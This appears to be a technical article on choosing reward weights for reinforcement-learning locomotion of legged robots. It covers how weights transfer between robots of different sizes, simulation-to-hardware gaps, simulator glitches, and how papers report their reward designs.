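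They then searched over the weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, and both together. Each search had the same budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC. The search program gave many candidates short training runs and continued only the promising ones. The table shows median results from five searches, each tested with ten new seeds. Higher scores are better except in Lunar Lander, where the score is landing time.

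| Task and algorithm | Weights searched | Default settings | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 3 | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3 | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Four-legged Ant, PPO | 3 | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Robot arm wiping a table, SAC | 7 | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 4 | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

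Searching over the weights and hyperparameters together helped the simulated humanoid most. For the Ant it was no better than searching over the hyperparameters alone, and for the wiping arm it was only a little better. Which single search works better also depends on the algorithm. For the humanoid, tuning only the weights beat tuning only the hyperparameters with SAC, but not with PPO. The best argument for searching over both is that an engineer can't know in advance which needs more tuning.

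The larger search space slowed the search surprisingly little. In the SAC experiments, the joint search usually matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget. Choosing the weights at random while the program optimised the hyperparameters also gave most of the benefit, with scores of 5,913 for the humanoid with SAC and 134 for the wiping arm. With so few weights, many combinations probably work once the hyperparameters are right.

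None of these rewards has more than seven adjustable weights. The humanoid is scored only on the distance it travels, so the experiments don't test smooth or natural walking. Tuning 15 reward weights and four hyperparameters together for a legged robot would mean searching over 19 numbers. It would be more practical to settle the control frequency and discount factor first, because both change what the weights mean, and then search over the learning rate and the few weights that matter most together.

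An engineer who expects to change algorithms later can also train policies with the best few sets of weights under a second algorithm before choosing a set. For five sets with three seeds each, that takes 15 more runs, or 45 hours at three hours per run.

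## Why do published weights fail on another robot?

Weights tuned for one robot can fail on another, even with the same algorithm, because a different robot is a different learning context. Changing the robot also changes the size of the reward terms. A heavier robot needs more torque to take the same step, so the same torque weight subtracts more from its reward. Weights carry over fairly well between robots of similar size and build. To cover a wider range of robots, engineers have to rescale the terms or use a reward that depends little on the robot's size.

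### How reward terms grow with a robot's size

If two robots have the same shape and materials but one is twice as heavy, the heavier one is only 1.26 times as long (the cube root of 2), because mass grows with the cube of length. Joint torque is force times lever arm, so doubling the forces and lengthening the lever arms by a factor of 1.26 multiplies torque by about 2.5 and squared torque by about 6.3. In general, squared torque grows as mass to the power 8/3.

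In the earlier example, an A1 with 10 N·m in every joint lost 0.24 per step to the torque penalty. Halving its torques gained 0.18, enough to offset a velocity error of 0.18 m/s. For a robot of the same shape and twice the mass, the penalty would be 1.52, slightly more than the 1.5 reward for perfect velocity tracking. Halving the torques would then gain 1.14, enough to offset an error of 0.6 m/s. If standing took half the torque of walking, this robot would score higher by standing still when commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s.

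Other terms change much less, and some shrink. Like a pendulum, a leg swings more slowly the longer it is, so the time per step grows with the square root of leg length. The table shows the effect of doubling the mass, assuming that both robots use the same gait, each at a speed that suits its legs, and that both controllers run at the same rate.

| Quantity in the reward | Change for twice the mass |
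|---|---|
| Squared joint torque | × 6.3 |
| Force on the feet | × 2 |
| Squared vertical velocity | × 1.26 |
| Foot height | × 1.26 |
| Foot air time | × 1.12 |
| Body tilt | × 1 |
| Squared change in joint targets | × 0.79 |
| Squared joint acceleration | × 0.63 |

If the weights stay the same, the torque term counts ten times as much relative to the joint acceleration term as it did on the lighter robot. Multiplying all the weights by one number can't correct this, because the terms have changed by different factors.

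### Joints, motors and feet

Many reward terms are sums over the joints, so they also grow with the number of joints. In the set-up of Sabatini and colleagues, the G1 humanoid has 37 controlled joints and the A1 has 12. If every joint moved the same way, the G1's acceleration penalty would be about three times the A1's. Their weights on acceleration and action rate are half as large for the humanoids as for the A1, which corrects part of the difference. *Shape Your Body* and *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* average these terms over the joints or feet instead of summing them.

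Motor gains affect how a penalty on the policy's actions relates to torque. A motor controller calculates each joint's torque by multiplying the gap between the target and current angles by a stiffness gain. In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) used a gain of 35 for the A1 and 85 for ANYmal. Moving a target by 0.1 rad therefore changes the torque by 3.5 N·m on the A1 and 8.5 N·m on ANYmal, although the action-rate penalty is the same. Mass alone is a poor guide to the gains. Two earlier methods that derive them from a robot's mass gave 400 and 430 for ANYmal, and Rytz and colleagues considered both too risky for a full test on the real robot.

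Some terms contain a height, time or force that suits only one robot. *CrossBFM* (2026), which transfers behaviour between humanoids, uses rewards written for the G1, some of which require the tip of an arm to be at least 1.0 m above the ground. A robot 0.66 m tall can't earn such a reward, however heavily the term is weighted. In recorded motions, the G1's arm tips are below 1.0 m about 94% of the time, so *CrossBFM* sets the new threshold at the height that the other robot's arm tips stay below 94% of the time. This raises the threshold to 1.16 m for a humanoid called M3. *Shape Your Body* similarly multiplies its target for foot air time by a measure of the robot's size.

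Joint limits and stance matter as well. Menlo's *Reward Design*, part of the documentation for the Asimov humanoid, describes a reward that borrows many terms from work on the Booster humanoids. Asimov's feet are closer together, so it tips sideways more easily, and Menlo strengthened the penalties on body rotation to compensate. Its ankles also have a limited range of motion, so Menlo set the tolerance for deviation in ankle roll to only 0.12 (presumably in radians), compared with 0.5 at the knee. Using one tolerance for every joint would have rewarded poses that the ankles can't reach.

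Even the balance between staying upright and moving fast can depend on the robot's body, so *ECo-MoE* (2026), which trains robots of many designs, fixed the weight on movement at 1 and ran a small grid search over the other three weights.

### Raibo's weights on ANYmal C

Kim and colleagues, who replaced most penalties with limits, ran the most direct test of whether weights transfer to another robot. They built a conventional reward with twelve terms and tuned its weights on Raibo until the robot walked well and stayed within its physical limits. One term rewarded following the velocity command, and the others covered body contact, joint speed, joint acceleration, torque, smoothness, air time, foot slip, foot clearance, normal joint posture, hip movement and unwanted body motion.

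They then trained ANYmal C with the same weights, except that they divided the torque weight by the ratio of the masses. ANYmal C is twice as heavy as Raibo and has differently shaped legs. The resulting policy followed its velocity commands poorly, and its joints moved far from their normal angles. The posture penalty had kept Raibo's joints near their normal angles but was too small to do so on ANYmal C.

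Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the size of the terms. They plotted the mean and spread of each term for both robots and found that several terms differed greatly. They argue that correcting the weights is hard because the terms affect one another and their sizes keep changing during training.

This explanation fits the scaling argument, but the plots can't prove it. They probably show trained policies, so some terms may differ because ANYmal C walked badly. A stronger test would rescale each weight so that its term contributes as much as it did on Raibo, then train again, but the paper doesn't include one.

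Their correction for mass was probably too small. When they trained both robots with their own method, the average torque was 29.5 on Raibo and 60.3 on ANYmal C, so its square was about four times as large on ANYmal C. Halving the weight would still leave the torque term about twice as large as Raibo's. A similar excess in the twelve-term reward would have made the posture penalty relatively weaker.

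### Three weights and eleven limits

Kim and colleagues' own method uses three reward terms, for velocity tracking, torque and smoothness, and replaces the rest with eleven constraints. Some constraints, such as the one on foot slip, limit an average. Others limit how often something happens. For example, parts other than the feet may make contact in at most 2.5% of steps.

They trained seven simulated robots, weighing 11 to 135 kg, with a velocity weight of 10 and a smoothness weight of 0.06. They changed only the torque coefficient, which the program then multiplied by Raibo's mass divided by the robot's mass. The table shows this coefficient and three of the limits.

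| Robot | Torque coefficient before mass correction | Highest average foot slip (m/s) | Smallest foot lift (cm) | Highest average height of the highest foot (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo | 0.005 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Hound | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 |
| ANYmal B | 0.005 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 |
| ANYmal C | 0.003 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Go1 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 5 | 9 |
| Mini Cheetah | 0.03 | 0.2 | 5 | 9 |
| Atlas (two legs) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 |

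All seven robots learned to walk within their limits, but moving between robots took more than changing "only one coefficient". For a quadruped of a different size, the engineer also adjusts the allowed body height and the two foot heights. Atlas needed a looser slip limit because the simulator models its feet as boxes, while the quadrupeds have round feet. It also needed a different gait pattern for two legs, and the researchers chose its hip range after watching videos of the robot.

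These limits are still easier to set than weights. A 7 cm foot lift is clearly high for a robot that stands 30 cm tall, but it isn't obvious what a torque weight of 0.005 means. The method also has an advantage in the comparison because some limits come from the new robot's description file, and a copied table of weights doesn't contain that information.

The constraints also make it safer to change the remaining weights. Kim and colleagues doubled the torque weight in one run and the smoothness weight in another. Each change improved the term it targeted, and the robot still satisfied all the constraints. Average foot slip was 0.15 m/s with the original weights and 0.16 and 0.15 m/s in the two new runs, below the limit of 0.2 m/s. In the toy task with ordinary penalties, however, adding a gait term had brought back some of the slip. Doubling a weight is a mild test, since the torque coefficients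 in the table differ by a factor of 30.

Performance didn't transfer perfectly either. In the main comparison, ANYmal C tracked velocity about as well as Raibo. In a second test, with an exponential velocity kernel and the same coefficients for both robots, the velocity error was about 50% higher on ANYmal C (0.547) than on Raibo (0.367), though Kim and colleagues consider this similar to the first result. They show the twelve-term reward's error on ANYmal C only in a plot, so it is hard to say exactly how much better their method did.

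### How far the torque weight has to fall

The torque weights researchers chose for different robots can be compared with the scaling rule. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the ratio of torque weight to velocity weight is for the heavier robot. It includes Kim and colleagues' correction for mass.

| Lighter and heavier robot | Mass ratio | Growth in squared torque for robots of the same shape | Reduction in torque weight |
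|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo and ANYmal C | 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| A1 and ANYmal D | 4.2 | 45 | 13 |
| Mini Cheetah and Atlas | 12 | 800 | 370 |

The middle row uses the weights from Sabatini and colleagues and the masses of 12 and 50 kg from Rytz and colleagues. The last row assumes that the Mini Cheetah is the 11 kg robot and Atlas the 135 kg one.

In each row, the reduction lies between the mass ratio and the growth predicted for robots of the same shape. Real robots of different sizes also differ in shape, and the researchers didn't try to keep the torque contribution exactly equal, so a close match to the prediction would be surprising. But dividing the weight by the mass ratio clearly doesn't reduce it enough. For Atlas, the weight would still be about 30 times too large.

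An engineer can get a better starting value for the torque weight without any training. They simulate both robots holding a normal standing pose, sum the squared joint torques for each, and divide the published weight by the ratio of the new robot's sum to the original robot's. This method follows from the scaling argument but is untested in these papers. It corrects only the torque term, which usually has the largest error.

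### Robots that share one set of weights

Several projects have used the same weights on very different robots. Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues, in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2021), trained nine types of robot with two, three, four or six legs, using the same rewards and learning settings for all of them. Their walking reward has three main parts:

- the speed of the body in the desired direction, with a weight of 1;
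- the speed of the feet in that direction, with a weight of 0.5;
- an upright posture, with a weight of 0.1.

The simulated six-legged robot reached 0.59 m/s, the four-legged ones 0.62 and 0.70 m/s, and the two-legged ones 1.20 to 1.45 m/s. The three-legged robot reached 0.01 m/s, a tenth of the researchers' minimum speed for walking. A real four-legged robot learned to walk at about 0.3 m/s after roughly 40 minutes of practice.

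This reward has no penalty on torque, joint acceleration or changes in the action, so it lacks the terms that vary most between robots. The controller partly replaced these penalties by averaging each joint's last five targets and keeping the joints within a set range. The robots also used the same motor modules in different arrangements. The experiment therefore shows that a short reward can suit many body shapes, but it doesn't test whether a long list of penalties works across motors of very different strength.

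Rytz and colleagues used twelve reward terms to train a single policy on 40 variants of each of four quadrupeds (the A1, the Aliengo, ANYmal B and ANYmal C). The policy estimates the robot's masses and dimensions from its recent movement. It worked on simulated robots from the A1 to ANYmal, and on a real ANYmal. Neither this policy nor those from five other methods succeeded consistently on the simulated Laikago, which was not among the training robots.

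Their torque weight is −0.00003 and their velocity weight is 3, a ratio of one to 100,000. Sabatini and colleagues use the same ratio for ANYmal, but one 13 times larger for the A1. If the torque term is again a sum of squares, an A1 with 10 N·m in every joint would lose only 0.036 per step, about 1% of its reward for perfect tracking. The shared weight therefore suits the heavy ANYmal but does little to make the lighter A1 save effort. That is a workable compromise if the aim is for every robot to walk.

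Sabatini and colleagues' tables show the more common practice of using different weights for different robots. The A1, Go1 and Go2 share one set of weights, and the larger ANYmal B and D share another. The two sets have the same weights on vertical velocity, joint acceleration and action rate, but different weights on torque, velocity tracking and air time. The H1 and G1 humanoids each have their own set. The G1's turning weight is twice the H1's, its penalty on sliding feet is less than half as large, and it has an extra term for its fingers. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a single model learns from many quadrupeds, but each robot keeps the weights already optimised for it, and Boston Dynamics' Spot has its own reward formulas.

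*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* provides the strongest case for sharing weights between robots. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of about a thousand computer-generated robots, and report that one table of weights, combined with averaged terms and rising penalties, worked for all of them. They still changed four weights for the humanoids to improve the style of the gait, including raising the velocity weight from 2 to 3.

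*PolyMorph* (2026) tests the value of such averaging more directly. It trains one policy with one reward for many robots, including Raibo, ANYmal C and Atlas, and adjusts the reward terms for each robot's body. Without this adjustment, the size of the terms depended more on the robot, the policy earned a lower return, and the share of episodes that ended early varied more between robots. The last result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how the reward is scaled. A shared reward can therefore work for both Raibo and ANYmal C, the pair on which Kim and colleagues' twelve weights failed, if its terms account for each robot's body.

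In the successful cases, either the robots are similar in size and build, or the reward omits, averages or gives little weight to terms that change with the robot. These studies show that many robots can learn to walk with the same weights. None of them compares the shared weights with a set tuned separately for each robot, so they don't show how much speed, efficiency or smoothness each robot loses.

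## Why do weights tuned in simulation fail on hardware?

Weights can fail even on the robot they were tuned for, because a simulation never matches the real robot exactly. Real motors respond late, real floors are hard, and real batteries supply limited power. Tuning makes these differences matter more, since the weights that score best in simulation may do so partly because of the simulator's errors. Heavier penalties on jerky motion and hard impacts can correct some of the resulting faults, but they make the robot slower, and other faults require a better simulator.

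### How tuning selects for simulator errors

A policy's simulated score is the score it would get on the robot plus an error, which is positive if the policy benefits from a flaw in the simulator. A search for the highest simulated score therefore favours policies with large positive errors as well as policies that would score well on the robot.

Suppose an engineer tries 100 sets of weights whose scores on the real robot have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's errors vary independently by the same amount. On average, the set that scores highest in simulation is 17.7 points above the mean there but only 8.9 above it on the robot, where the best set would have scored 12.5 above. Trying 1,000 sets finds better weights but widens the gap, with the top set in simulation averaging 22.9 points above the mean there and 11.5 on the robot.

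Extra seeds average out luck between training runs, but they don't correct this, because all the runs use the same simulator and can benefit from the same flaw. The example may also understate the problem. If a few sets of weights let the policy exploit a glitch worth 50 points, the search will almost certainly choose one of them.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. The paper defines it for policies, but the same formula works for weights:

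bias = E[max Ĵ(w)] − max E[J(w)]

Here Ĵ(w) is the score of the weights w in the simulators used for tuning, and J(w) is their true score under one possible version of the physics. Both maxima are over w, and E is the average over the possible versions. The bias is never negative, even if the simulator's settings are too high as often as they are too low.

One remedy is domain randomisation, training in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as mass and friction. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), the bias shrinks on average as the number of versions grows. But if the motors respond instantly in every version, a policy that relies on this will score well in all of them.

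The reward weights affect which simulator errors a policy can exploit. Suppose the real motors respond 0.02 seconds late and the simulated ones respond at once. That delay is 2% of a cycle for a leg that swings once per second, but 30% for a leg that shakes 15 times per second. At 30%, a force meant to pull the leg back arrives so late that it mostly pushes the leg further in the direction it is already moving. With a light action-rate penalty, the policy may learn to balance with fast corrections that work in simulation but shake the real robot. A heavier penalty favours slower corrections, which the delay affects less.

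If the simulator uses soft contacts, the ground gives way slightly and stamping produces lower peak forces than it would on concrete, so a foot-force weight that looks sufficient in simulation may be too small on hardware. The policy can also rely on sudden bursts of torque that the real motors can't produce if the simulated motors can change their torque instantly (unlimited torque bandwidth).

### One training procedure, three motor models

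ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which makes their response hard to predict. Hwangbo and colleagues trained walking policies with the same procedure and three models of these motors:

- The ideal model delivered any commanded torque at once.
- The analytical model ran the motors' actual control code with measured physical constants, plus delay, damping and friction values that the researchers tuned by hand.
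- The learned model was a small neural network that predicted torque from each joint's recent position errors and speeds. Its training data came from the real robot.

On the real ANYmal, the policies trained with the ideal and analytical models could not take a single step without falling. Their limbs shook violently, probably because the models did not account for delays properly. The policy trained with the learned model walked. Its average speed was off by 2.2%, 1.1 percentage points worse than in simulation.

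Even a good motor model can be less accurate on the movements that training favours. The learned model's torque predictions were off by 0.74 N·m on held-out recordings and 0.97 N·m on data from the trained walking policies. The ideal model's errors were 3.55 and 5.74 N·m. Recording the learned model's training data took less than four minutes, whereas the researchers spent more than a week tuning the analytical model without much success.

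Because the training procedure stayed the same, the motor model is the likely cause of the difference. But the researchers don't report retuning the weights for each motor model, so the comparison doesn't show whether retuning could compensate for a bad one. A much heavier smoothness penalty might have stopped some of the shaking. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also had serious trouble running their policies on a real Go1 until they added a learned motor model.

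### Documented simulator faults

Simulators sometimes let two bodies overlap and then push them apart, which can throw a robot or an object at high speed. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) trained the G1 humanoid to copy videos of people climbing and sitting, and the recorded motion occasionally passed through the terrain. The researchers limited the speed at which the simulator separates overlapping bodies to 0.1 m/s and added two penalties to discourage the policy from exploiting the simulator's physics.

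An engineer can test whether such a glitch decided the result of a run. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) does this for simulated robot arms by replaying a recorded run with the same actions but limiting the ejected body's speed for 0.3 seconds around the glitch. If a failure becomes a success, or the reverse, the result was sensitive to the glitch. As a control, the method applies the same limit to runs without a glitch, since any change in the physics might alter the result. The same test would suit a walking policy with a suspiciously high score.

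A fault in a learned simulator, a network trained on recorded data to predict the robot's next state, is harder to see. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several for ANYmal D. They predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded time steps contained a fall. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes therefore ended in one. When the researchers ran the same policies in an ordinary physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. Raising the penalty for falling would not have helped, because the penalty almost never applied in the learned simulators.

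The researchers then rebuilt the simulator to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and penalised the policy for entering uncertain situations. One policy trained this way stood still, and another fell in every episode. The rebuilt simulator now predicted a fall by about step 17 of every episode. These tests compare two kinds of simulator and don't include a real robot, but a policy that falls in ordinary simulated physics is unlikely to do better on hardware.

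*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) found the fault in its simulator by comparing recordings of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot accelerating from a standstill to 4 m/s on hardware and in simulation. With the baseline policy, the knee's commands and torques clearly differed between the two. The researchers used CMA, the search method described earlier, to fit the simulator's physical settings to the robot. A policy trained in the fitted simulator matched the hardware much better. Some mismatch remained because the simulator still left out limits on how the robot distributes electrical power.

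Unmodeled looseness in the joints can also cause failures on hardware. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), policies trained without modeling this looseness in the humanoid's leg mechanism were brittle on the real robot.

### Which faults can weights repair?

Changing a weight can fix a fault if the simulator measures the harmful quantity well enough to distinguish better motions from worse ones, even if the values aren't exact. For example, if simulated impact forces are always half the real ones, doubling the foot-force weight compensates for the error, or quadrupling it if the term squares the force. The table applies this rule to the faults above.

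| Fault on the robot | Can a weight repair it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky commands | Usually | The simulator knows the commands exactly |
| Joints that reach their limits | Usually | The simulator knows the joint angles |
| Hard footfalls | Partly | Simulated forces may be too low but still show which steps are harder |
| Shaking due to motor delay | Partly | Slower corrections depend less on timing, but the delay remains |
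| High battery use | Only as well as the simulator estimates it | Many losses are missing from the estimate |
| Falls that the simulator never predicts | No | The penalty never applies |

Battery use provides the clearest test. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, started with a walking policy and tried to reduce the power that a real four-legged robot drew from its battery. The usual penalty estimates each motor's power from its torque and speed:

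power ≈ max(torque × speed + c × torque², 0)

The second part of the formula is heat, and the constant c depends on the motor. Nai and colleagues compared the formula with a network trained on battery measurements from the robot. The table shows how much power each method saved, presumably excluding the robot's idle power.

| Walking speed | Saving with the formula | Saving with the learned estimate |
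|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% |

The researchers searched over the penalty's weight for both methods and tried a wider range for the formula. So the formula probably did worse because of what it measures, rather than because its weight was poorly tuned.

A learned estimate has its own errors, which a policy can also exploit. Nai and colleagues therefore kept each new policy close to an earlier one, collected new data on the robot and retrained the estimate. They found that the best weight could change whenever the estimate did, so they repeated the weight search in every round.

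### What people change for hardware

When weights tuned in simulation fail on a robot, researchers mostly raise the penalties on jerky motion, impacts and joint limits. They rarely publish the earlier weights. For instance, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report their weight of −100 for exceeding a joint's range, but not the weights from their earlier runs.

The table lists penalties for which the papers give a reason. The weights are not comparable between rows, because the formulas differ.

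| Robot | Penalty | Weight | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (*Visual Imitation*) | Change in action | −8 | The real robot can't move too quickly |
| G1 (*Visual Imitation*) | Ankle action | −4 | Ankles should stay near neutral |
| G1 (*Visual Imitation*) | Joint position outside 98% of its range | −50 | Keeps joints away from their limits |
| Go1 (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz) | Joint speed over its limit | −10 | Safety |
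| Go1 (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz) | Squared foot force | −0.00002 | Softer contact and less risk of damage |

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also say that they penalised changes in action more heavily than other work does, with a weight of −1.5. Suppose that all 12 of the Go1's actions change by 0.1 in one step. If their formula uses the length of the change, the penalty is 0.52, or 10% of the reward for perfect tracking of linear velocity. With the weights that Sabatini and colleagues use for the same robot, the penalty is 0.0012, or less than 0.1% of that reward. Part of the difference comes from the formulas, because squaring makes the penalty for small changes much smaller. An engineer who wants to suppress small, rapid shaking could therefore change the form of the term as well as its weight.

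Alegre and colleagues tuned AMOR's weights directly on their two-legged robot. They published separate scales for the robot and for a simulated humanoid, and the scale for changes in action is 150,000 times as large for the robot. The two characters have different bodies and motors, so hardware needs can't explain the whole difference, but the larger scale for the robot fits the other examples. *GeCCo* also includes several smoothing terms so that its motions will transfer to hardware.

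Hardware tests can also show that penalties are stricter than the robot needs. Hwangbo and colleagues' policy for getting up after a fall worked on its first attempt on the real ANYmal, and its success rate rose to 100% after they relaxed the limits on joint speed.

### The cost of heavier penalties

A penalty on fast motion applies to both harmful shaking and a quick step that prevents a fall. If an engineer raises it to make up for errors in the simulator, it discourages useful fast movements as well as shaking.

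Suppose the A1 is commanded to walk at 1 m/s and its reward uses the usual velocity kernel, with a weight of 1.5 and s² = 0.25. Suppose also that walking at speed v incurs penalties of 0.3 × v², multiplied by a factor m. The table shows which speed earns the most reward.

| Penalty factor m | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.08 |

Raising the penalty by up to a factor of 6 slows the robot gradually, but at a factor of 8 it nearly stands still. An engineer who keeps raising a penalty until the real robot stops shaking may pass this point without warning and end up with a robot that hardly shakes only because it hardly moves.

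In Aractingi and colleagues' experiments, a heavier power penalty similarly made the simulated Solo12 follow its speed command less accurately. The ANYmal D policy that stood still under the uncertainty penalty never fell, but its speed error was 0.80 m/s.

Correcting the simulator leaves fewer errors for the reward's penalties to compensate for. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) keeps penalties in its reward, but fits a simulator to each legged robot and then trains without randomising the robot's dynamics. It still varies pushes, friction and terrain. The same software limits joint torque in simulation and on the robot, so the policy can't learn to rely on torque that isn't available on the hardware.

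### Do simulated rankings predict hardware rankings?

An engineer with 50 sets of reward weights can't test them all on a robot, so it matters whether the simulator ranks them correctly. The closest evidence comes from ranking trained policies, but these may have been trained with the same reward weights or may differ in other ways as well.

In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained a G1 humanoid with one published set of weights and two seeds. They saved policies from late in training, when the reward had levelled off, and scored each one in simulation and on the real robot. The table shows the rank correlations between the simulated and real scores.

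| Test on the real robot | Simulated score used for ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Reward during training | Negative |
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | The same test in a second simulator | Below 0.25 |
| Uneven, slippery ground, 5 policies | Full test reward, with simulated pushes | 1.0 |
| Uneven, slippery ground, 5 policies | Only the terms for body tilt and rotation, with simulated pushes | −0.3 |

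The last two rows use the same five policies, so the simulator went from looking perfect to looking useless because of the reward used for scoring. With only five policies, though, a correlation of −0.3 could easily be chance.

Khor and Weng also propose a more cautious score, calculated as if low-reward moments were somewhat more common on the robot than in simulation. At the best of several settings, it raised the correlation for stepping in place to 0.55, just short of statistical significance for 13 policies.

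Policies from the end of a single training run may perform about equally well on the robot, which makes them hard to rank. Policies trained with different sets of weights should differ more and be easier to rank, but searching over weights also creates more opportunity to select policies that score well only because of simulator errors. The study can't show which effect is larger.

Evidence from a motorised prosthetic leg supports testing several of the best simulated candidates on hardware. In *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee--Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026), three people with above-knee amputations each tried 25 controllers. For each person, the controller that worked best on the real leg ranked third, fourth or fifth in simulation, so testing the top five would have found it. The 25 included poor controllers from early in training, which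 made them easier to rank than a set of well-tuned candidates would be.

Simulated rankings can be much more accurate for robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results for picking up objects. But such policies usually learn from recordings of real robots, so they can't have learned to exploit the simulator used to rank them. Accuracy also varies with the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that success rates in Isaac Lab correlated with real ones at 0.65 for pushing a block but only 0.24 for threading a rope.

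A rank correlation counts every pair of policies that simulation ranks in the wrong order, even when the two perform almost equally well on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that penalises each misranked pair according to how much the two policies' real performance differs. This measure suits choosing reward weights, because confusing two good settings does little harm.

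In each round, Nai and colleagues trained policies with different weights and limits on change, kept the six best in simulation, and measured the battery power of all six on the robot. They used these measurements to choose which policy to keep, so the simulator only had to place a good policy among the top six.

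## What do papers report about weights and tuning?

Papers on walking robots usually print the final weights but rarely explain how the engineer chose them. A reader can see that a torque weight was −0.00003, but not whether this was the first value tried or the fiftieth. Many papers also leave out details needed to interpret a weight, such as the width of a kernel or the length of a time step.

### Ten papers on autonomous driving

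In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked for such omissions in detail. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and tried to reconstruct the complete task in ten of them. They looked for the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers described all four thoroughly, and the team had to write to the authors about the other nine.

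Asking first authors didn't always produce a definite answer. One only suspected that the discount factor had been 0.99, and another didn't know how much simulated time passed in each step.

Knox and colleagues also asked teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight that answered had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained policy.

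Missing details, such as the length of a time step, can matter as much as the weights. In one of the ten papers, a car has to cross an intersection. It loses 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Steps last 0.2 seconds, and the simpler episodes last at most 20 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 1 point. If we ignore discounting and the few steps that a crossing takes, a car that collides with probability q earns 1 − 11q on average, so crossing is better than waiting as long as q is below 2/11, or 18%. If a reader had to guess the time step and chose 0.1 seconds, a car that never moved would lose 2 points, and crossing would be better up to a collision risk of 27% with the same weights.

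With the full specifications, Knox and colleagues could make similar comparisons for nine of the ten rewards. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that stays parked, which few readers could have found from the published descriptions alone.

### From cars to legged robots

The finding about trial and error almost certainly carries over to robotics. Knox and colleagues suspected this from informal conversations, and the later survey by Booth and colleagues, in which 92% of practitioners tuned by trial and error, supports them.

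The one-in-ten figure is harder to generalize. Knox and colleagues chose the ten papers arbitrarily, and even in a random sample, one complete description out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Locomotion papers also commonly include a table of reward terms, which should make their descriptions more complete.

On the other hand, they have more to report. Most of the ten driving rewards had three to five terms. Kim and colleagues count the terms in five earlier papers on legged robots:

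- 6 in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020);
- 9 in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022);
- 10 in *RMA* (2021) and in the Mini Cheetah paper by Ji and colleagues;
- 14 in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* (2023).

An engineer has to choose more numbers than these counts include. Xing and colleagues compared their method with a conventional reward of 21 terms for the Unitree Go2. Besides its 21 weights, that reward contains at least ten other constants, including a target body height of 0.27 m, a target air time of 0.245 s and a gait cycle of 0.52 s. Some of these constants act as weights. For example, the velocity kernel adds twice the squared vertical speed to the squared tracking error, so the factor of two sets how much the reward penalizes bouncing.

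### Three recent robot papers

The table compares what three locomotion papers from 2025 and 2026 report. The papers are a convenience sample, too small to estimate how common each omission is. The last column describes the 21-term reward, a baseline.

| Detail | Huang and colleagues | Rytz and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Two-legged TRON1 | Several quadrupeds | Go2 |
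| Reward terms | 17 | 12 | 21 |
| Weights | All | All | All |
| Formulas | All, some apparently misprinted | Left to an earlier paper | All |
| Widths of velocity kernels | Both | None found | Both |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| Control steps per second | 50 | None found | 50 |
| Whether the code multiplies terms by the time step | None found | None found | None found |
| Schedule for the penalties | None found | None found | None found |
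| Sets of weights tried | None found | None found | None found |
| Training seeds | None found | None found | 5 for the paper's own method |
| Who judged the motion | None found | None found | None found |

All three papers list every weight, but none reports how many settings the researchers tried. A blank entry for the penalty schedule could mean that the researchers kept the penalties fixed or that they used a schedule and didn't report it.

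The papers do describe other curricula. Huang and colleagues made both the terrain and the commands harder during training, but they don't give the rule for moving up a level. Rytz and colleagues give their rule exactly, and a penalty schedule could be described just as briefly. Their program starts with robots close to the standard designs, widens the range by 0.01 whenever two measures of command tracking exceed 0.65 and 0.55, and narrows it again if either falls too low.

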